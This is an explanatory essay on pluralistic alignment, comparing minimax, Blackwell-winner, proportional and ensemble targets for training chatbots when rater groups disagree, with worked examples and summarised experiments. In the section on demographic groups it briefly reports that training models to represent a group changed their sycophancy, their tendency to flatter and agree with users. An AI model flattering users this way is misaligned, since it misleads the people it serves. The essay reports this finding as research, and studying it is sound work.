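| Always A (the minimax policy if 60% prefer A) | 50% | 0% |
| A 60% of the time | 30% | 20% |
| A half the time (the Blackwell winner) | 25% | 25% |

The two groups' guarantees add up to 50%, so no policy can guarantee both groups more than 25%. Guaranteeing both groups 50% would require giving A every time and B every time. The best guarantee shrinks with more groups. If each of n groups has its own favourite, the Blackwell winner gives each favourite with probability 1/n and guarantees each group 1/(2n), which is 5% for ten groups.

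### The compromise disappears

Adding a neutral response, C, reveals a weakness of this target. Suppose both groups rank C second, ahead of the other group's favourite. For the first group, the hardest rival to beat is still the policy that always gives A, and C loses to A just as B does. Giving C therefore doesn't improve either group's guarantee, and the Blackwell winner still gives A and B half the time each. If A and B are essays for opposite sides of a referendum and C is a balanced essay, the Blackwell winner never gives C.

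Max-min reward can do better here. If each group values its favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the other response at 0, always choosing C gives each group 0.9, while the even mixture gives each only 0.5. But if the groups valued C at 0.1, the mixture would be better. A developer who wants to protect groups therefore has to choose between scores that are hard to compare and win rates that can't show whether a compromise is good.

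### Why it matters who moves first

For a single win rate, von Neumann's theorem says that neither player gains from seeing the other's policy first. With two groups, the order makes a large difference. If the policy gives A with probability p and the rival gives it with probability q, the win rates are 1/2 + (p − q)/2 for the A group and 1/2 − (p − q)/2 for the B group. The lower of the two is

1/2 − |p − q|/2.

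If the rival commits first, the policy can copy it, and each group's win rate is one half. If the policy commits first, the rival can choose always A or always B, whichever is worse for the policy, and the lower of the two groups' win rates is at most one quarter.

The theorem doesn't apply because the lower of two win rates isn't an average over the rival's responses. With a single win rate, a policy's score against a rival that mixes A and B evenly is the average of its scores against always A and always B. The even policy's win rate is 25% in one group against always A and 25% in the other group against always B, but it is 50% in both groups against an even mixture of the two.

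Self-play, the usual way to train a minimax policy, also fails. Any policy ties with a copy of itself in every group, however badly it serves one of them. If each of two players tries to raise the lower of its two group win rates, the best reply to any policy is to copy it, so every policy is an equilibrium. Self-play could therefore settle on always choosing A and stay there.

### An experiment with self-driving cars

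Bhatia and colleagues tested the Blackwell winner on simulated driving. Fifty people compared five driving styles overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk. Style C won the overall comparisons, so it was the minimax policy. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets they had chosen in advance, and 41 other people compared these with the original styles. Of these people, 66% preferred one Blackwell winner to C, but 71% preferred C to the other.

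So the result depends on the target set, and the method doesn't determine which set is right. The evidence for the successful set is also modest, since the reported p-value is 0.03 and correcting for the two attempts would roughly double it.

The study is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because the car drew a new style every 18 time steps. In the longer, 80-step runs, a passenger could experience several styles in one ride, so the mixture may have felt like a compromise. Bhatia and colleagues give an example in which 60% prefer a comfortable style to a fast one, but most prefer a ride that mixes the two to a ride in either style alone. A chatbot user who gets a single essay sees only one style from the mixture. By the usual averaging, an even mixture in that example would win only 45% of comparisons against the comfortable style.

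### PROSPER and the penalised rival

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues adapt this idea to language models. Searching for the strongest rival among all policies is impractical, and a rival free to exploit any weakness on any criterion could make every policy look bad. They therefore charge the rival for moving away from the reference policy. The target becomes

max over π, min over k, min over π′, of P_k(π beats π′) + τ·KL(π′, μ).

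For a fixed policy and criterion, a formula gives the strongest rival. Its probability of giving response y′ is proportional to

μ(y′) · e^(−w_k(y′)/τ),

where w_k(y′) is the policy's win rate against y′ on criterion k. The rival favours responses that beat the policy, but only if the reference policy gives them often enough. Since the formula supplies the rival, the developer has only one policy to train and doesn't need the minimax theorem.

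In each round, the training algorithm, PROSPER, draws responses to every prompt from both the current policy and the reference policy. A judge compares them on each criterion, and the algorithm identifies the criterion on which the current policy does worst for that prompt. It then scores responses on that criterion, giving more weight to comparisons with the reference responses that are hardest for the policy to beat. Finally, it adjusts the policy so that the relative probabilities of responses change in line with their scores.

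Zhang and colleagues prove that if each adjustment is accurate enough, at least one round produces a policy whose value is close to the best possible, though it may not be the last round.

### Results on checklists

The criteria were checklist items judged by Qwen3-14B, as in Zhang and colleagues' measurements of cycles, and not the preferences of different groups of people. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared their method, PROSPER, with RLCF, an earlier method that combines the checklist scores into one reward. They also tried two simplified versions of PROSPER, one that used a single overall verdict per comparison and one that always used the reference policy as the rival. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmarks.

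| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Single overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Reference policy as rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

With separate criteria, PROSPER scored five points higher than the single-verdict version on Arena-Hard but almost the same on AlpacaEval. The average over five other benchmarks fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7. The score fell by about two and a half points on one of the five, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

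On 500 prompts not used in training, the judge preferred PROSPER's policy to the original model about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. These figures average over the checklist items, so they can hide a poor result on the worst item, which the method is meant to improve. *MixDPO* (2026) shows that overall alignment scores can also hide differences between subgroups, because they give more weight to the most common comparisons.

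### From criteria to people

These experiments don't test PROSPER as a way to protect rater groups. To extend it to that use, the developer would replace each checklist item with a preference model for one group. A good response can often satisfy every item on a checklist, but when two groups want opposite answers, any response will disappoint at least one of them.

The penalty on the rival also reduces protection for a group whose preferred answer is rare under the reference policy. In the two-group case, an even reference policy leads to an even mixture whatever τ is. But if the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives A about 71% of the time, because the rival that would expose the B group's losses has to move far from the reference. That figure is 52% when τ is 0.01 and approaches 90% when τ is very large.

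But a heavy penalty can bring back the compromise. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and a poorer compromise, D, equally often, and both groups rank D third. When τ is very large, the rival is the reference policy. Always giving C then wins 62.5% of comparisons in both groups, while the even mixture of A and B wins 50%.

PROSPER also protects the worst criterion on every prompt, whereas the max-min target of Chakraborty and colleagues averages over prompts before finding the worst-off group. Averaging lets groups take turns. Suppose two groups care about different prompts, and each values getting its preferred answer at 1 on the prompt it cares about and at 0.2 on the other. An even mixture of their preferred answers on both prompts gives each group an average of 0.3. Giving each group its preferred answer on the prompt it cares about raises that average to 0.5, but a group can then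 lose every time on a particular subject.

### Finding the groups

All of these methods need to know which group each rater belongs to. Halpern and colleagues report that developers typically group raters by demographics or by inferred patterns of preference. Inferring these patterns requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them, which most public datasets lack. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes MultiPref as one of the few that include rater identities. MultiPref contains 30,847 non-tied judgements from 227 people, or about 136 each.

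Inferring rater types also takes more computation. *BA-DPO* tested EM-DPO, which infers types of rater and trains a policy for each. With three types and four rounds, EM-DPO took five times as many training steps as any other method tested, so the researchers ran it only on their smallest model, with half a billion parameters.

Demographic labels are easier to collect, but they protect people only when opinions differ between demographic groups. If 60% of men and 60% of women prefer A to B, a Blackwell winner based on gender always gives A. The 40% who prefer B never get it, just as under the minimax policy.

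Training a model to represent a demographic group can have side effects too. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) evaluated 156 combinations of model, group and training method. The models' fit with their target group's opinions improved unevenly. Their *sycophancy*, or tendency to flatter and agree with users, also changed differently for different groups, even when the prompt didn't indicate who was asking.

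### Which groups count?

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of algorithm. If everyone belongs to one group, the Blackwell winner is the minimax policy. If each rater is a separate group, every response that is somebody's clear favourite gets the same probability, so a single rater who wants B can make the policy choose B half the time, even when the other 999 raters want A.

Splitting a group in two changes nothing if both halves have identical preferences, since they have the same guarantee, but it changes the probabilities if the halves disagree over a detail. Suppose half of the A group prefers a version A1 and the other half A2. If the developer recognises these as separate groups, A1, A2 and B each get a third of the probability. The chatbot then gives a version of A two thirds of the time instead of half, even though nobody has changed their mind about B.

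When one group is very small, protecting both groups equally greatly reduces the share of raters who get their preferred response. Moving from the minimax policy to the even mixture lowers that share from 60% to 50% with a 60/40 split, but from 99% to 50% with a 99/1 split. In the 99/1 case, a policy that always gives the majority's favourite beats the mixture in 74.5% of comparisons.

Protecting each group separately also gives organised raters more influence. Under the minimax policy, a coordinated 5% of the pool can swing only close contests. If the clustering procedure treats them as a separate group, they could get their preferred response half the time in a two-group contest, whatever the other 95% think. So could a small group that shares a dangerous misconception, so a developer would need grounds for refusing to protect a group on a particular question.

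Defenders of group protection can reply that the developer doesn't have to adopt the max-min target in full. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this target may be too cautious and lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances the worst-off group's results against the average, but leave open how to choose it. A developer could also ignore groups below a minimum size, although groups just below the cut-off would then have no protection. With a Blackwell winner, the developer can set a different threshold for each group. Thresholds of 30% for the A group and 20% for the B group lead to a policy that gives A 60% of the time, which is also the proportional target for a population split 60/40.

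## Should the model reproduce the spread of opinion instead?

Under the *proportional target*, the model gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. A tiny group's preferred answer therefore gets a tiny share of responses, whereas methods that protect the worst-off group can give it half.

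### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can accommodate people who disagree:

- An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, often in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
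- A *steerable* model answers from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture, a school of ethics or an individual user.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Only the last of these is the proportional target. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before sending it out, and doubt that it suits customer support. They also note that it can conflict with Overton pluralism. A model that always explains both A and B can't give A alone 60% of the time.

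Their own experiments suggest that ordinary preference training moves models away from the proportional target. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's answers, measuring the distance between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. After training, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The distance rose in all but one of the comparisons they reported. These are old models, and picking a survey option is very different from writing a response.

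### What a proportional policy gives up

Suppose 60% of raters prefer y to z, and a policy gives y 60% of the time and z otherwise. Against a rival that always gives y, the policy ties when it gives y and wins with 40% of raters when it gives z. Its win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 46%, so it isn't minimax.

| Policy | Users who get their preferred response | Win rate against always giving y |
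|---|---|---|
| Always y (the minimax policy) | 60% | 50% |
| Proportional | 52% | 46% |
| Each user's preferred response | 100% | 70% |

The table assumes that users are split like the raters. The last row requires the system to know each user's view.

With two responses, the proportional policy never loses by much. If a share s of raters prefers y, the policy's win rate against y falls short of one half by (1 − s)(s − 1/2). The shortfall is largest with a 75/25 split, where it is 6.25 percentage points. The share of users who get their preferred response is lower than if the model always gave y, by twice the shortfall.

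Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always select a Condorcet winner and also give every group's favourite some probability. If a method selects the winner every time, every other favourite has zero probability. A developer must therefore choose which property to give up.

The case for the proportional policy has to rest on fairness between the groups, or on the value of keeping several views in circulation. How strongly the minority cares isn't a good argument for it. If each member of the 40% cares less than 1.5 times as much as each member of the 60%, always giving y produces the highest average utility. If they care more than that, always giving z does. Choosing between y and z at random never produces a higher average than the better of the two.

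### Matching the scores of a reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, keep the ordinary reward model but change the second stage of training. Instead of charging for distance from the reference policy, they maximise

the average of r(y) − log π(y), over responses y drawn from π.

The second term rewards the policy for spreading its probability. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so it achieves preference matching. With a 60/40 split, y's score is 0.41 higher than z's. Since e^0.41 is 1.5, the policy gives y 1.5 times as often as z, or 60% of the time. Ordinary training with a KL penalty and τ at 1 would give y only 14% of the time if the reference policy gave it 10% of the time.

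The method needs only pooled comparisons. Xiao and colleagues prove that it matches the reward model exactly if training finds the best policy and the language model can represent any distribution. They also prove that no essentially different penalty does this. The impossibility result of Shi and colleagues concerns games between policies, so it doesn't contradict this one. But if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe the raters, a policy that matches the reward model may not match the raters.

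The number of possible responses causes another problem. Llama 2 builds text from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, so there are about 10^450 possible strings of 100 pieces, nearly all of them nonsense. Scoring a string 100 points lower divides its probability by only about 10^43, so the nonsense strings together can still be more probable than the sensible answers. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the model failed to produce natural text. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the words in a text are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training.

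They fixed this by matching scores only among meaningful responses and heavily penalising all others. They then measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and the distribution that its reward model implied. The divergence was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 2.23 and 1.16 after ordinary training. Neither policy came close to an exact match, and the test compared them with a reward model's preferences, not directly with people's.

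The fix doesn't solve the problem of paraphrases. If z can be worded in two equally good ways and y in only one, the two versions of z together get 57% of the probability, even though 60% of raters prefer y to z.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) change the reward model instead. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, they give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, this is a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Training fits these distributions so that a random score for y exceeds a random score for z about as often as raters prefer y to z. A wide spread suggests people are judging by different standards.

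In tests on pooled data in which some votes were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, the method detected the hidden disagreement. Ranking responses by the low end of their score ranges also made a chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training. This ranking steers the policy away from divisive responses, which is a different goal from the proportional target. With normal distributions, the method can't represent a majority cycle either, because the response with the higher mean always wins the majority.

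### Estimating shares from pooled comparisons

Kim and colleagues directly target the share of raters who rank each response first. Pooled preferences limit these shares but don't determine them. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the share of votes y gets in its worst comparison. If y gets 30% of the vote against its strongest rival, at most 30% of raters rank it first.

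The method finds this upper limit, u(y), for every response and makes the policy's probabilities proportional to the limits. Each response then gets at least its true share divided by the sum of all the limits. With only two responses, the limits add up to one and the policy matches the true shares exactly. With more, the sum can exceed one, but a developer can calculate it to see how good the guarantee is for a given prompt. Kim and colleagues also show that no method using pooled preferences can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of responses.

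The method limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A group with a share w of raters can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 70% when w is 40%. The minimax policy has no such limit and can give a group's favourite every time, even if the group is well short of a majority.

A setting, β, moves the policy between the two goals by giving extra weight to responses with high limits. When β is zero, the policy follows the limits exactly. As β grows, the policy comes closer to always giving the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

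Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The reward-maximising and minimax policies won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a film chosen at random, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. With β at zero, the proportional method won only 60%, but it gave every film a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who ranked it first. Raising β increased the method's win rate to 78% but reduced that minimum from 49% to zero.

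Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters. With β at zero, the worst-represented colour got 9% of its share, while under DPO it got almost nothing. The win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different tastes in style, the lowest ratio was 50%, compared with 38% for DPO, and the win rate was only slightly lower. The two methods differed little when groups were defined by expertise. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence and say that how to measure proportionality in a language model remains an open problem. They did not test a minimax policy on language models.

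### An ensemble of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the single reward model with several weighted ones. For every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the models that score y above z should equal the share of raters who prefer y. They call this *pairwise calibration*. A developer could then train a policy on each reward model and, for each request, draw one of the policies according to the weights.

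The data must include several raters' votes on each pair. Many developers already collect these votes but keep only the majority's verdict. The developer doesn't need to know who the raters were.

A small ensemble can be fairly accurate. Suppose we draw k raters at random and build a reward model that reproduces each rater's preferences. If a share p of all raters prefers y to z, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error is at most ten percentage points. This proves only that a good ensemble exists, since a developer doesn't know any rater's full preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the 2025 paper uses an approximate procedure that adds one model at a time, each trained on the errors left by the previous ones.

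The experiments used four datasets and eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to match the raters' votes better than any single model could if each of its preferences were treated as unanimous. That comparison is easy to win, because a single Bradley-Terry reward model can also predict a 63/37 split. The advantage of an ensemble is that its members give their highest scores to different responses. The researchers checked this by having each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. They didn't train a policy on each model or ask people to rate the results.

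Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the right proportions, because populations with different favourites can produce the same pooled preferences. In the earlier example where every comparison was a tie, a calibrated ensemble might give y2 half the time even though it was nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues' method would give each response a third of the time as a hedge.

None of these methods needs group labels. The ensemble needs several votes per pair, while the others can work with one.

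### The targets compared

The table applies the targets to the five raters from the colour example and to the cycle with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%. It assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons.

| Target | Blue / red / green | y1 / y2 / y3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who rank each first | 60 / 40 / 0 | 45 / 30 / 25 |
| Minimax policy | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| Preference matching | 38 / 51 / 11 | 40 / 35 / 25 |
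| Kim and colleagues' method, β = 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 45 / 30 / 25 |
| Perfectly calibrated ensemble | 60 / 40 / 0 | 45 / 30 / 25 |

In these two cases the pooled preferences happen to determine the shares exactly, so two of the methods recover them. Preference matching gives green 11% of the time, although every rater prefers red to green, because the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent a unanimous preference.

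In the cycle, the proportional policy wins 45% of comparisons against a rival that always gives y1. In return, the middle group gets its favourite 30% of the time instead of 10%.

### Errors and prejudices

On factual questions, a proportional policy repeats a minority's false beliefs, as in the earlier vaccine example, but it also sometimes gives the correct answer when the majority is wrong. Developers who expect most raters to be right about facts therefore have good reason to prefer majority rule for these questions.

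Prejudice raises the same problem. Sorensen and colleagues warn that under distributional pluralism, the model will often express a harmful opinion if it is common. They suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, and Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Both remedies require somebody to decide which questions are open and which answers are reasonable, and the raters' votes don't provide a way to decide.

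Developers using the ensemble method can partly filter out bad reward models by removing those that disagree with the population unusually often. But the disagreement rate is averaged over all prompts, so a model that shares most people's tastes and is wrong only about vaccines would be kept, while one with harmless but unusual tastes might be removed. The guarantee that removing outliers preserves calibration is also weak at realistic accuracies. If an ensemble has a typical error of 10 points and the developer removes models that disagree more than three times as often as the best possible model, plus a margin, the guarantee allows the typical error to rise to 60 points.

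Choosing which population to match is also difficult. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution of opinions a general chatbot should reproduce, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

### Responses that nobody ranks first

Exact proportionality counts only first choices, so it gives no weight to a good compromise. Suppose ten equal groups each have their own favourite and all rank the same compromise second. The compromise beats each group's favourite with 90% of raters, so the minimax policy always gives it. The proportional policy gives only the favourites, so it wins just 10% of comparisons with the minimax policy. The 6.25-point limit on the shortfall applies only when there are two responses.

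A compromise that every group ranks second is one of the best cases for the minimax target. Most people would probably be happier with their second choice every time than with their favourite one time in ten. But the minimax policy chooses the compromise only if no group has a majority. If one of two groups has 60% of raters and both rank the compromise second, the policy always gives the larger group's favourite.

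Kim and colleagues' method would give the compromise 47% of the time in the ten-group example, because pooled preferences can't show that nobody ranks it first. If each group orders the other groups' favourites at random, the pooled preferences are the same as in a population where 90% of raters rank the compromise first and 10% rank it last. The method has to allow for both possibilities. Kim and colleagues leave using lower-ranked preferences to future work, and anyone who takes that up would first have to decide how much a second choice should count.

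### Giving each user their own view

A steerable model avoids the conflict between groups if it knows what each user wants. The minimax policy can also avoid it if the prompt contains that information and raters judge responses by how well they suit the user, as in the earlier vegan example.

*Personalisation*, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most detailed form of steering, needs data about individuals. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that represent each user as a point in a shared space and estimate that point from a handful of the user's preferences. If users are split 60/40, personalisation satisfies more of them than always giving the majority's response only if the estimate is right more than 60% of the time. A system that knows only a user's age or nationality might not be that accurate.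 Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotyping.

Even perfect personalisation may have drawbacks that comparisons of single responses don't measure. Someone who always gets an essay for their own side of a referendum is satisfied each time but never reads the case for the other side. In the earlier example, one in ten people changed their minds after reading an essay against their view. Under perfect personalisation, nobody would change their mind this way, even if their view rested on a mistake.

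The 2025 paper by Halpern and colleagues recommends a small ensemble partly for this reason. Users would choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of getting a personally tailored model. This limits how closely the system can follow one person's opinions, but a user who always picks the same viewpoint could still see little else. Personalisation is easier to defend for tone, length or dinner ideas, where a user loses almost nothing by not seeing other people's preferences.

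### When one response can present several views

A single response can often explain each side of a contested question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a 2024 argument that current alignment training already allows this, because long conversational answers usually include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to cover several views by itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined the outputs of models for different communities and used another model to summarise them.

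A balanced response, like the neutral response in the earlier two-group example, can satisfy people much better than a random choice between one-sided answers. If raters split 60/40 over a referendum, each might value an essay for their own side at 1 and an essay for the other side at 0. A balanced response then has a higher average value than either the minimax or the proportional policy, as long as people value it at more than 0.6.

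The minimax policy won't choose the balanced response if a majority of raters prefers an essay arguing their own side. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to favour assertive answers, which could produce such votes. A developer could instead ask raters which response would best serve a user whose view they don't know. If a majority prefers the balanced response to each alternative, it is the Condorcet winner and the minimax policy always gives it. In that case the conflict between minimax and balance came from the question put to raters, and the developer can keep the minimax target.

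A balanced response still requires choices about which views to include, how to order them and how much space to give each. Including a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they say models struggle to do this. Halpern and colleagues (2025) think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a calibrated draw on highly contested issues, but they warn that an answer that seems neutral can still frame the question in a biased way. Raters may disagree about these choices too, but less is at stake than when the system picks one side.

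A model can't present several views when a user wants a one-word answer or when it has to book one restaurant as the user's agent. It can ask what the user prefers, or use a majority or proportional rule if it can't ask. Asking doesn't help when people disagree about whether the model should fulfil a request at all. If a user asks for instructions that could help someone commit a crime, a model that only summarises the arguments for and against providing them has refused the request.
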